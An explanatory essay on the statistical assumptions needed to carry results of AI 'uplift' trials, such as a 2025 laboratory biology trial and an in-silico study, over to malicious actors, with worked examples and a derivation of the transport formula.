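# Identification assumptions for carrying AI uplift trial results over to malicious actors

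## Uplift trials and the claim about attackers drawn from them

An uplift trial is a randomized experiment that measures how much an AI system helps people with a task relevant to misuse. Volunteers attempt the task, some with access to the AI system and some without, and researchers compare the results. Uplift is the change in a person's performance caused by that access, relative to other stated resources, usually the internet. The best-known trials concern biology. AI developers and several governments worry that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could help untrained people produce biological weapons. Some developers run uplift trials before they release a model.

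That decision depends on uplift among attackers, but researchers cannot enrol attackers in a trial. Someone planning mass murder is unlikely to volunteer, and no ethics board would approve a study that trained him. Researchers therefore measure uplift in students and other volunteers, and they or their readers apply the result to attackers. This is called transport, which means inferring an effect in a target population (here, some group of attackers) from a trial whose participants do not belong to it. Transport can be sound, but it depends on assumptions about how the two groups differ, and randomizing the volunteers does not ensure that those assumptions hold.

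### What randomization identifies

Suppose a volunteer works for eight weeks with an AI system and succeeds at a laboratory task. Whether the AI helped depends on what the same person would have achieved without it in the same eight weeks, which nobody can observe. Statisticians therefore define two potential outcomes for each person. Y¹ is the result with AI access, and Y⁰ is the result without it. Each equals 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the person's uplift is Y¹ − Y⁰. Let A stand for AI access (1 with, 0 without) and Y for the result that actually occurs. Y equals Y¹ for a person with access and Y⁰ for a person without it, so we never observe both potential outcomes for the same person.

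X stands for measured covariates, which are traits, such as laboratory experience, that people have before anyone assigns them AI access. U stands for unmeasured traits. D is 1 for volunteers and 0 for attackers. The table below lists six invented people, and X is 1 for those who have worked in a laboratory. No experimenter could fill in such a table, because it contains both potential outcomes for each person.

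| Person | D | X | Y⁰ | Y¹ | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (volunteer) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 (volunteer) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 (volunteer) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 (volunteer) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 (attacker) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 (attacker) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Among the four volunteers, half would succeed with AI and a quarter without it. Their average uplift is 25 percentage points as a risk difference (the first rate minus the second), or 2 as a risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second). Persons 1, 2 and 4 have the same X, but only person 2 benefits, so they must differ in something in U, perhaps patience.

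An experimenter who sees none of this can still recover the 25 points on average. She randomly picks two of the four volunteers to get AI access. There are six equally likely pairs, and depending on the pair, she would observe a difference in success rates of −50, 0, 0, 50, 50 or 100 points. These six results average 25, but none of them equals 25, and one has the wrong sign. With more volunteers, the possible results would cluster more closely around the true average effect.

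The method works because a lottery takes no account of who is skilled or patient. People with AI access are therefore, apart from chance, a fair sample of all the volunteers, in the traits that nobody measured as well as in the measured ones. In symbols, with E[…] for an average and the bar for "among people with":

E[Y¹ | D = 1] = E[Y¹ | A = 1, D = 1] = E[Y | A = 1, D = 1]

The first equality holds because of the lottery. The second requires consistency, the assumption that the result observed under a treatment is the potential outcome for that treatment. The same two steps give the average of Y⁰, and subtracting gives the average uplift among volunteers. Assumptions and data of a given kind identify an effect when together they determine its value. Sample size affects how well a trial estimates an identified effect, not whether the effect is identified.

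The two attackers' average uplift is 50 points. It would be zero if person 5's Y¹ were 0, and 100 if person 6's Y¹ were instead 1. Neither change would alter any result the experimenter could get from her six draws. Every value of the attackers' effect is compatible with the same trial data, and having ten thousand volunteers instead of four would not narrow the range. The lottery decides which volunteers get A but has no influence on D, that is, on who volunteered. The same problem arises when applying the result to students in another city or to next year's applicants, although it is usually easier to argue that their differences from the volunteers are harmless.

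### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports what it describes as the largest and longest trial of AI uplift among novices in a physical laboratory. Active Site, a non-profit research group, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Earlier evidence had come mostly from benchmarks, which are sets of questions put to the model alone, and from studies in which people searched for information or wrote plans. Hong and colleagues wanted to know whether good performance on such tasks carries over to laboratory work, where much depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by practice and seldom write down.

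Active Site advertised at universities around Boston, on social media, on recruitment platforms and at community events. It accepted adults with sufficient English and no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. It turned away anyone who refused random assignment or the laboratory's safety rules. Participants were paid by the hour, with a bonus for completing the protocol. Of the 153 people who enrolled, 81% were undergraduates. Half came from biological fields, about a third from other sciences, engineering or mathematics, and the rest from the humanities and elsewhere. On a 30-point scale of biology experience, 84% scored 10 or below.

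All participants first took the same four-hour course in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI arm and 76 to the internet arm, with separate draws for the morning and afternoon shifts. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five laboratory tasks that together model a workflow for producing a virus. They worked alone and received goals and safety training but no protocols. The internet arm could use search engines, textbooks and videos, but filters blocked AI tools. The AI arm could use the same resources plus mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The staff who judged the results did not know which arm each sample came from.

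Hong and colleagues preregistered completion of all three core tasks as their main outcome. Four of the 77 people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five of the 76 in the internet arm (6.6%) completed all three. The risk difference is about −1.4 percentage points, and the risk ratio is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The data are therefore consistent with AI access cutting these volunteers' success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

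The trial had only nine successes in total, too few to show that AI gives no uplift, even for these volunteers. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and about 75 people per arm would have given them a 90% chance of detecting a difference of that size. The tasks proved far harder than expected. At the internet arm's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had roughly 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success (an odds ratio of 2.0), which would raise the success rate to about 12%. A trial of this size would therefore miss such an effect almost two times in three.

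Other measurements pointed modestly upward. In the cell culture task 68.8% of the AI arm succeeded against 55.3% of the internet arm, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues split the work into 22 monitored steps, a larger share of the AI arm had completed 21 of them. They also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once, after seeing the data, and from it they estimated a risk ratio of 1.42 for a "typical" task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (A credible interval contains the true value with the stated probability, provided the model is right.)

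The figure of 1.42 is a model's prediction for new tasks and new participants, not a ratio observed in the trial. For the three core tasks that made up the registered outcome, the same model gave 1.32, and the observed ratio was 0.79. Such a model has to draw its new participants from the spread of ability that it fitted to the 153 volunteers. Its prediction therefore extends the result beyond the data to more people like them, but contains no information about people who differ from them in ways that matter. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

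The estimate is also specific to the treatment tested. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks for the biosecurity group SecureBio and the research institute RAND. They looked at one task that began with choosing materials, which people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis credited 56 of the 60 people in the AI arm who reached this step with the right choice. The notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked, and 12 of those 29 finished the task. The models had often given wrong advice. Nobody can know how many of the other 31 would have failed at the bench anyway, but poor bench skills now seem to explain less of the low success rate than they first did. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans expect that trials with newer models could find greater uplift.

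### Large uplift on a computer

In the same month, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) reported a very different result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. They gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts working without AI had been scored on four of the sets, and the AI-assisted novices beat them on three. The models alone often scored higher than the AI-assisted novices, which suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of them.

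Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds to one condition each. Another ten, with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, switched between working with and without AI by a fixed rule rather than at random. Alternation lets researchers compare each person's results with and without AI, which removes stable differences in ability. Researchers must still assume that neither task order nor practice favoured one condition.

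The two studies' confidence intervals do not quite overlap (one ends at 2.62, the other begins at 2.63), but the studies measured different things. Hong and colleagues counted people who finished physical work, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy on written, multiple-choice and coding problems. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) takes this contrast as a sign that uplift is greater for digital analysis than for bench work. That seems plausible, but the studies also differed in participants, time limits and scoring, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gap comes from the tasks.

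Both studies followed similar work from 2024. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) found mild and statistically insignificant gains from GPT-4 among 100 biology experts and students. Mouton and colleagues at RAND concluded that the models of the time did not increase access to dangerous information.

### From volunteers to "novice threat actors"

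None of these researchers studied anyone who intended harm. Yet people often draw conclusions about attackers from such work, and they can switch from discussing the participants to discussing attackers within a sentence.

The biological weapons section of Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a study with 20 participants. An outside firm recruited people with no scientific or technical education and at most an undergraduate degree. Ten used Beam, whose parameters Reflection published for anyone to download, and ten used Kimi K3, another open model. Each had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, with no laboratory work, and an expert scored the plans. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. Eight of the ten Kimi K3 users and nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, and one Kimi K3 user scored 56 points, about 85%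 of that group's total. From these results, the company concluded that "neither model offers material bio uplift to novice threat actors".

That sentence has problems unrelated to attackers. The study had no arm without AI, so it could compare one model with another but could not measure uplift over the internet or over no help at all. Reflection also does not state whether it assigned the two models at random. Still, assuming that a score cannot fall below zero, the ten Beam users' average uplift on this scoring scheme cannot have exceeded their average score of 0.4, whatever they would have scored unaided. "No material uplift" is therefore a reasonable enough description of those ten people's results, but ten people are a very small sample. If one in ten scores above zero, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of similar people who would do so runs from about 0.3% to 45%.

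The larger step is from the participants, who were members of the public recruited by a contractor, to the threat actors the sentence is about. Reflection lists the small sample, the absence of laboratory work, the lack of statistical significance and the choice of a single virus as limitations. It comes closest to addressing who took part when it remarks that the findings may not generalize to other "threat pathways and threat models". Yet in stating the study's purpose, it already describes the person receiving the model's help as a novice threat actor. If the people who attempt attacks are more like the participant who scored 56 than the eight who scored zero with the same model, the group's median of zero is the wrong number to look at. Reflection also had a good deal of other evidence when it rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", but this study was the only one of its own biological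 tests that observed people using the model.

More careful work also draws conclusions about attackers from these trials, but with less emphasis. Zhang and colleagues write that they chose a diverse set of novices "to represent different threat vectors", and they conclude that the pool of people with enough rare knowledge to attempt misuse is growing. Hong and colleagues designed their laboratory to simulate a "novice actor" who acquires skills without outside help, and they offer their upper bound on average uplift as a basis for policy debate. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* treats controlled studies of volunteers as evidence on "threat-related capability". The Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* opens with the question of how easily a malicious person without scientific expertise could make a pathogen, and its evidence includes the results of both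 2026 studies.

The step need not be wrong in any of these cases. Volunteers with little training may well be a fair stand-in for some attackers, and they are far better evidence than a benchmark on which no human being used the model at all. What the authors leave out is the reason for thinking so. Written in the notation above, the trial estimates the first of these quantities and the conclusion concerns the second:

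- average uplift among volunteers: E[Y¹ − Y⁰ | D = 1]
- average uplift among attackers: E[Y¹ − Y⁰ | D = 0]

Applying a trial's result to attackers requires a premise that links their potential outcomes to the volunteers'. The crudest premise is that the two groups' averages are equal. A weaker premise is that these averages are equal among people who share certain traits, which would let a researcher reweight the volunteers' results to match the mix of those traits among attackers. Either premise could hold for one kind of attacker and fail for another. Where it fails, the volunteers' uplift could overestimate or underestimate the attackers'.

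## Which effect, and among which attackers

Before a trial can bear on the quantity sought, E[Y¹ − Y⁰ | D = 0], someone has to define each part of it. D = 0 denotes attackers, and it is not obvious who counts as one. Y denotes success, which could mean success at the trial's task or in a whole attack. The superscripts compare having AI with not having it, although many attackers may already have it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) advises researchers to define the target population, task and setting, and to read a single study as evidence about one such configuration. With attackers, different definitions can give very different numbers even when the facts stay the same.

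### People who would attack anyway and people drawn in by AI

AI can affect whether a person attempts an attack as well as how the attempt goes. Let T¹ be 1 if a person would attempt an attack with AI access and 0 if not, and let T⁰ be the same for that person without AI (T stands for "tries"). Let Y¹ and Y⁰ be the results the person would get with and without AI if he made the attempt, whether or not he would choose to. A person has a real success only if he tries and gets a good result, so AI changes his real success by T¹Y¹ − T⁰Y⁰. That expression takes a different form for each of four kinds of people. The last column gives an invented example.

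| Group | T⁰ | T¹ | Change in real success | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Committed | 1 | 1 | Y¹ − Y⁰ | 100 people, from 5% to 7%: 2 more successes |
| Newcomers | 0 | 1 | Y¹ | 50 people, 3% succeed: 1.5 more successes |
| Deterred | 1 | 0 | −Y⁰ | nobody |
| Abstainers | 0 | 0 | 0 | no change |

Without AI, only the 100 committed attackers try, and 5 succeed. With AI, 7 of them succeed, along with 1.5 of the newcomers on average, for a total of 8.5. Of the 3.5 extra successes, 2 come from uplift among people who would have attacked anyway and 1.5 from new attempts. The example leaves out attackers whom AI might deter, such as someone a chatbot convinces that his plan is hopeless.

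Statisticians call this sorting principal stratification. Frangakis and Rubin coined the term, and *Translating questions to estimands in randomized clinical trials with intercurrent events* (2021) traces the idea to earlier work by Robins on patients who would survive under either treatment. The pair (T⁰, T¹) describes what a person would do in each case, so getting AI access does not change it. *Bayesian inference for a principal stratum estimand to assess the treatment effect* (2018) makes the same point about patients who would or would not relapse under each of two treatments, and concludes that such a pair can count as a trait that people have before treatment. It can therefore define a population, and D = 0 could mean any of these:

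- the committed attackers, whose success rises by 2 percentage points
- the newcomers, whose real success rises by 3 points, from zero
- everyone with the intent to attack. If there are 1,000 such people, 850 of them abstainers, the average rise is 0.35 points (3.5 successes among 1,000 people).

All three figures correctly describe the same world. For a trial, the committed attackers are the natural choice of D = 0. They attempt the attack with or without AI, so their uplift on an assigned task is the same kind of quantity as the change in their real success. This is not true of the newcomers, who attempt the attack only with AI. If 1% of them would have succeeded if made to try without AI, a trial on them would find an uplift of 2 points, while their real contribution is 3.

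A trial cannot supply the missing part, because it assigns everyone the task. In the Active Site trial, T was in effect 1 for every participant. The trial would produce the same results whether AI would draw in no newcomers or 5,000. If researchers let volunteers decide whether to start, they would learn how AI affects willingness to do paid laboratory work, which is a poor guide to willingness to commit murder.

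Observing real attackers does not solve the problem either. In the example, success per attempt rises from 5% to about 5.7% (8.5 out of 150). That rise is only a third of the committed attackers' true uplift, because the newcomers are less able and pull the average down. With 100 newcomers instead of 50, success per attempt would stay at exactly 5% while the number of successful attacks doubled from 5 to 10. If AI had instead drawn in trained biologists, the comparison could overstate the uplift. *Conditional separable effects* (2020) states the broader rule that when a treatment affects whether a later event happens, comparing only the people who experienced the event does not in general give a causal effect.

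An investigator also can't easily tell the committed from the newcomers, since nobody observes what the same person would do both with and without AI. It helps to assume that AI never deters anyone from attacking. *Defining and Estimating Intervention Effects* discusses the equivalent assumption, called monotonicity, that a treatment sometimes prevents kidney failure but never causes it, and finds this not completely plausible even in that setting. If monotonicity holds for attackers, everyone who attempts an attack without AI is committed, and everyone who holds back despite having AI is an abstainer. Those who attack with AI could still be either committed or newcomers.

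People disagree about how large the group of newcomers might be. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries that AI could give many malicious but otherwise average people the ability to kill on a large scale. It also notes that attacks with biological weapons are extremely rare, even though the United States produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biological and biomedical sciences a year. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University concludes that people with the skills do not necessarily want to use them. The rarity of attacks is good evidence that few skilled people want to attack, but it is weaker evidence against Amodei's concern, which is about people who want to attack but lack the skill. Some of those people might otherwise have attacked with guns or explosives, in which case the harm they would have done that way has to be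 subtracted from the harm attributed to AI.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), produced for the non-profit SaferAI, tries to quantify both channels by modelling nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. An uplift trial gives the most direct evidence about the chance of success. For one scenario, ransomware against small firms, nine security experts estimated how AI would change every factor. They disagreed far more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about probabilities of success. Murray and colleagues point out that this is partly because a probability cannot exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no such limit. Still, the disagreement suggests that some of the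 greatest uncertainty concerns factors that a trial does not measure.

### The trial task and the whole attack

Suppose D = 0 means the committed attackers. Y could still be whether an attacker would succeed at the trial's own task. This reading is closest to the data, because only the people change between the trial and the claim. But readers of a safety report usually want to know whether AI makes a whole attack more likely to succeed.

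An attack includes steps that no volunteer attempts. In 1995 the cult Aum Shinrikyo made enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill 14 people on the Tokyo subway. According to Transformer, the cult could have killed hundreds or more if it had released the sarin as originally planned. Most evaluations of AI and biological weapons test help with design and production, and much less is known about how much AI helps with the operational side of an attack.

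Murray and colleagues treat an attack as a series of steps that must all succeed, so its chance of success is a product:

P(attack succeeds) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

Suppose a trial covers only step 1 of an attack and finds that AI raises success there from 20% to 40%. Suppose also that one in ten of the people who pass step 1 without AI complete the rest of the attack. If the same is true with AI, the attack's chance of success rises from 2% to 4%, so a 20-point uplift on the task becomes a 2-point uplift on the attack. But people who pass step 1 only because of AI may be weaker at the later steps. If they finish half as often as those who would have passed without it, the attack's chance of success with AI is 3%. If AI also helps with the later steps, so that 15% of everyone who passes step 1 finishes, the chance is 6%. The trial's results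 would be the same in all three cases.

The product also assumes that every step is necessary. Murray and colleagues call this a first-order approximation, and it can fail when attackers have another route. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. One warned that finding no uplift on one pathway does not rule out uplift on unstudied ones. A researcher working on a cybersecurity trial doubted whether its laboratory environment was realistic enough for the measured uplift to matter. Attackers may also use AI to go after different targets. A hacker who moves from small firms to large ones might succeed less often but do more damage, so a lower success rate would not mean that AI had made him less dangerous.

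*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test whether results on a harmless stand-in task carry over to a dangerous one. Researchers would score tasks on several dimensions and measure how similar they are. They would extend the stand-in's results to the dangerous task only if it first predicted performance on other harmless tasks within a set distance of it, for instance by explaining more than 25% of the variance in new data. This would be better than choosing tasks by intuition, but the extension to the dangerous task would remain untested, since nobody can ethically run that task. A task can also predict who performs well on another task without predicting how much AI helps there. If the same talented people do best at both, the correlation will be high even when AI helps with only one of them. Comparing the uplift on pairs of harmless tasks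 would be a better check, but it would take many trials.

### Attackers who already use AI

The internet arm of the Active Site trial had no AI tools, so "without AI" had a clear meaning. Few attackers are in that position today, because search engines display AI-written summaries and anyone can download an open model. Comparing AI with no AI shows how much AI as a whole has added. A developer deciding whether to release one more model needs instead to compare the tools attackers have now with those tools plus the new model.

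Reflection's small study looks a little better in this light because its comparison group used Kimi K3, which attackers could already download. That group was closer to the comparison needed for the release decision than an internet-only group would have been.

Always comparing with current tools is risky because the baseline moves. Suppose four successive models raise the committed attackers' success from 5% to 5.5%, 6%, 6.5% and 7%. Each developer can truthfully report an increase of half a percentage point, but nobody reports the total increase of 2 points. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called this a "boiling frog" problem. Murray and colleagues instead compare a world in which AI gives attackers negligible help with one in which all of them use it fully. This captures the whole change, but it attributes the gains from earlier models to the latest one.

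Attackers also choose whether to use AI, and those who use it may be the ones who gain most from it. Suppose 50 of the 100 committed attackers already use it. They succeed 9% of the time and would succeed 5% of the time without it. The other 50 would succeed 5% of the time either way, perhaps because they are bad at using it. The average uplift across all 100 is still 2 points, but taking AI away from its current users would lower their success rate by 4 points, and giving it to the rest would have no effect.

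Chiu and Dahabreh (2022), in *Selection on treatment in the target population of generalizability and transportability analyses*, examine this problem in medicine. Their example is a trial that compared a new blood thinner, dabigatran, with an older one, warfarin. Analysts who want to apply such a trial to ordinary patients often collect records only of patients who take one particular drug, say warfarin, and adjust the trial's results to match those patients' measured traits. Chiu and Dahabreh show that the adjusted result is in general neither of two things the analysts might want:

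- It is not the effect among all patients, because the people who take warfarin may differ from the rest in their measured traits.
- It is not the effect among warfarin users either. Outside the trial, patients may end up on warfarin for reasons missing from the records, such as a low risk of stroke. Trial participants with the same recorded traits got their drug by lottery, so they are not comparable.

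In Chiu and Dahabreh's simulation of 100,000 people, the new drug raised the rate of bad outcomes by 6.4 points among all patients in the target population and lowered it by 14.9 points among those using the older drug. The adjusted trial result was a reduction of 0.1 points, which is close to neither. They built the simulation to show that the error can be large, so it is little evidence of how large the error usually is.

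The same could happen with attackers. A researcher might build a profile of them from accounts that AI companies have banned for misuse, since the account holders are among the few people whose intentions are known. Everyone in that sample uses AI. Some may have turned to it because they lacked skill, others because they did not worry about leaving a record. Matching trial volunteers to this sample on age and education would not give the effect among all attackers, and would not reliably give it even among those who use AI. Matching would give the effect among AI users if the account data included every trait that influenced both the choice to use AI and the chance of success, but that seems unlikely for accounts known mainly through their messages.

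Chiu and Dahabreh advise that, in most such analyses, sampling from the target population should not depend on treatment. Here that means profiling attackers whether or not they use AI. A sample of attackers from before chatbots existed meets this condition automatically, and if AI deters nobody, everyone in it is also a committed attacker. But such attackers are few, and today's attackers may differ from them.

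### Lone actors, groups, insiders and states

Committed attackers are a mixed population. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, lone actors gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, but their lack of expertise and practical skill still limits them. Organized groups can do more with the same information because they pool skills and equipment. Insiders, such as laboratory employees, can get around identity and authorization checks, which makes safeguards built into a model less effective against them. States may gain less in relative terms because they start from a high level, though a modest improvement could matter more for them. The review recommends reporting uplift separately for each kind of user.

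These expectations are reasonable but largely unmeasured, and the cyber models do not fully support them. Murray and colleagues sort attackers by a five-level scale from RAND, which runs from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Across their nine scenarios, AI did not consistently help either the weaker or the stronger attackers more. That result is also weakly supported, because in eight of the scenarios a language model playing the part of security experts produced the estimates, and one human expert reviewed them for plausibility.

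AI developers seldom say precisely which attackers they have in mind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (James Zhang, 2026) surveys the safety policies that twelve developers had published by April 2026. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, OpenAI's policy refers to novices with "a basic relevant technical background", Amazon's to someone who is not a subject-matter expert, and Meta's to actors of low, moderate and high skill. The policies of Cohere, Naver and Nvidia describe no attacker. Zhang points out that when two companies assume different attackers and then compare their uplift results, they are comparing changes from different baselines.

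His remedy is to describe every hypothetical attacker by six attributes: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. Each has four or five levels. Organization, for example, ranges from a group of one to four people who do everything themselves to an institution of a hundred or more. The grid allows 12,500 combinations, far more than anyone could test, and many are implausible. In practice, it makes researchers state which few they mean before they see the results. It also shows that calling an attacker an "expert" leaves most of the attributes unspecified. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) distinguishes groups of hundreds of researchers with doctoral-level skills from solo actors with postdoctoral expertise and limited facilities. Both are skilled, but they differ in most of the other attributes, and neither resembles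 the Active Site volunteers.

Uplift for groups is also hard to infer from individuals, because a group's potential outcomes are not the average of its members'. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) treats group uplift as a separate subject of study, but expects most laboratory studies to recruit college students. Suppose five people each have a 5% chance of success alone and a 7% chance with AI. If the group needs only one of them to succeed, and their results are independent, its chance rises from about 23% to 30%, a gain of over 7 points compared with 2 for each person. If each member has to complete a different step, the group's chance is tiny with or without AI. A trial in which people work alone, as they did at Active Site, cannot show which pattern a real group would follow.

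An average over all types of attacker can also hide the type that matters most. Suppose 95 of the 100 committed attacks come from lone actors, whose success rises by 1 point, and five come from groups, whose success rises by 21 points. The average uplift is again 2 points, but the groups account for more than half of the extra successes, and probably for more of the harm. A trial of novices that correctly found an uplift of 1 point would have missed the larger uplift among groups.

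The Active Site trial therefore comes closest to estimating how much adding mid-2025 models to an internet without AI changes success at the same laboratory tasks, among lone attackers who have little laboratory experience and would make the attempt anyway. This narrow target excludes insiders, states, people who would make the attempt only because of AI, and every later step of an attack.

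## Conditional exchangeability and the transport formula

Even for that narrow target, the trial's average may be the wrong estimate, because the people whom AI helps most may make up a larger share of attackers than of volunteers. In a hypothetical trial of 1,000 volunteers, for example, 800 have no laboratory experience and 200 have some, whereas half of the attackers have some.

| | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift | Share of volunteers | Share of attackers |
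|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No laboratory experience | 10% | 14% | 4 points | 80% | 50% |
| Laboratory experience | 30% | 45% | 15 points | 20% | 50% |

The success rates come from the volunteers. Their average uplift is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 15 = 6.2 points. If AI would help attackers as much as it helps volunteers with the same experience, the attackers' average uplift is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 15 = 9.5 points. Applying the trial's average to the attackers would then understate their uplift by about a third.

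The arithmetic is easy, but it is hard to know whether the condition it depends on holds. Statisticians who work on medical trials have spelled out what must be true for such a calculation to give the right answer.

### The five conditions

*Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) gives five conditions that are jointly sufficient. Below, x is any value of the measured traits X, and a is 1 (with AI) or 0 (without).

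- Consistency: a person who receives treatment a gets the result Yᵃ. This also means that taking part in a trial affects results only through the assigned treatment. It would fail if volunteers worked harder because staff were watching.
- Exchangeability between trial arms: E[Yᵃ | X = x, D = 1, A = a] = E[Yᵃ | X = x, D = 1]. Volunteers with the same measured traits have the same average potential outcomes whichever arm they land in.
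- Positivity of treatment: P(A = a | X = x, D = 1) > 0. Every kind of volunteer has some chance of landing in either arm.
- Exchangeability between volunteers and attackers: E[Yᵃ | X = x, D = 1] = E[Yᵃ | X = x, D = 0]. Volunteers and attackers with the same measured traits have the same average potential outcomes.
- Positivity of participation: P(D = 1 | X = x) > 0 for every x found among attackers. Every combination of the needed traits that occurs among attackers could also occur in the trial.

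Randomization ensures exchangeability between the arms and positivity of treatment. Consistency usually holds inside a trial with a well-defined treatment, but "AI access" must also mean the same thing for attackers as for volunteers, and the conditions of a real attack may prevent that. Randomization does not ensure the last two conditions, and Dahabreh and colleagues call one of them, exchangeability between participants and non-participants, "strong and untestable".

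The Active Site trial's two-week limit on hands-on experience shows how positivity of participation can fail. If such experience changes uplift, the trial provides no information about attackers who have worked in a laboratory for a year. Researchers could limit their conclusion to less experienced attackers, or extrapolate with a statistical model that they cannot check against the trial data.

### Equal success rates or equal uplift

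In the form above, exchangeability between volunteers and attackers requires two matches at each x: the groups must have the same success rate without AI and the same success rate with it. Dahabreh, Petito and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causally interpretable meta-analysis*, use a weaker form that requires only the same average effect:

E[Y¹ − Y⁰ | X = x, D = 1] = E[Y¹ − Y⁰ | X = x, D = 0]

The weaker form can hold when the stronger one fails. Suppose that, among people without laboratory experience, steady hands add 15 percentage points to the chance of success with or without AI, because a chatbot can't do the pipetting. Suppose also that a third of the inexperienced volunteers have steady hands, compared with two thirds of the inexperienced attackers. Nobody has measured steadiness, so it is not part of X.

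| People without laboratory experience | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady hands | 20% | 24% | 4 points |
| Unsteady hands | 5% | 9% | 4 points |
| All volunteers (one third steady) | 10% | 14% | 4 points |
| All attackers (two thirds steady) | 15% | 19% | 4 points |

The attackers do better than the volunteers both with and without AI, so the stronger form is false. The weaker form still holds because both groups gain 4 points from AI. The trial therefore gives the right uplift for these attackers but the wrong success rates.

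For the average effect, X therefore has to include only the effect modifiers that differ between volunteers and attackers. Researchers can leave out some traits that make people good at the task, such as steadiness of hand. They can also leave out a trait that separates the two groups almost perfectly, such as an extremist ideology, if it does not change how much AI helps. But researchers seldom know in advance which traits modify an effect, so Dahabreh and colleagues, in their tutorial, recommend including as many predictors of the outcome as possible, even when only the effect is of interest. They warn against adding traits that predict participation but not the outcome, since these make some estimates noisier without making the transport more accurate.

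The weaker form identifies the attackers' average effect but not their separate success rates with and without AI, as *Efficient and robust methods for causally interpretable meta-analysis* (2019) states. Among 1,000 attackers like those in the table, AI adds 40 successes. The trial alone would suggest that the total rises from 100 to 140, but it actually rises from 150 to 190. The increase may be enough for a developer who wants to know how much its model adds, but a government deciding how many attacks to prepare for needs the total.

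Whether uplift is equal across groups also depends on the scale. In the same table, the risk ratio is 1.4 for the volunteers and about 1.27 for the attackers, so steadiness does modify the risk ratio. Boughdiri, Berenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for the Transportability of Population-Level Causal Measures*, note that an effect can look uniform on one scale and vary on another.

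Some papers make a stronger assumption than either form. *Causal inference methods for combining randomized trials and observational studies* (Colnet, Mayer and colleagues, 2020) ranks the published versions from strictest to weakest. The strictest requires that, given X, the pair (Y⁰, Y¹) be statistically independent of who takes part. Volunteers and attackers with the same X would then have to match both in the share who succeed only with AI and in the share who succeed only without it. An average uplift of 4 points could mean that AI helps 4% of people and hurts nobody, or that it helps 10% and hurts 6%. Transporting the average does not require distinguishing these cases, so it does not require the strictest version.

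### Deriving the formula

Let p(x) = P(X = x | D = 0), the share of attackers with traits x. The derivation starts from the attackers' average uplift, which nobody can observe, and replaces one piece at a time until only observable quantities remain. It follows the proof by Dahabreh, Petito and colleagues.

1. E[Y¹ − Y⁰ | D = 0] = Σₓ E[Y¹ − Y⁰ | X = x, D = 0] × p(x). An overall average equals the average of the group averages, weighted by the size of each group. This needs no assumption.
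2. = Σₓ E[Y¹ − Y⁰ | X = x, D = 1] × p(x). Exchangeability between volunteers and attackers, in its weaker form, allows the swap of D = 0 for D = 1. Positivity of participation ensures that there can be volunteers at every x in the sum.
3. = Σₓ (E[Y¹ | X = x, D = 1] − E[Y⁰ | X = x, D = 1]) × p(x). The average of a difference is the difference of the averages. This is arithmetic again.
4. = Σₓ (E[Y¹ | X = x, D = 1, A = 1] − E[Y⁰ | X = x, D = 1, A = 0]) × p(x). Exchangeability between the trial arms allows the AI arm to stand in for all volunteers with AI, and the other arm for all volunteers without it. Positivity of treatment ensures that both arms can contain people at every x.
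5. = Σₓ (E[Y | X = x, D = 1, A = 1] − E[Y | X = x, D = 1, A = 0]) × p(x). By consistency, the results that occurred are the potential outcomes in question.

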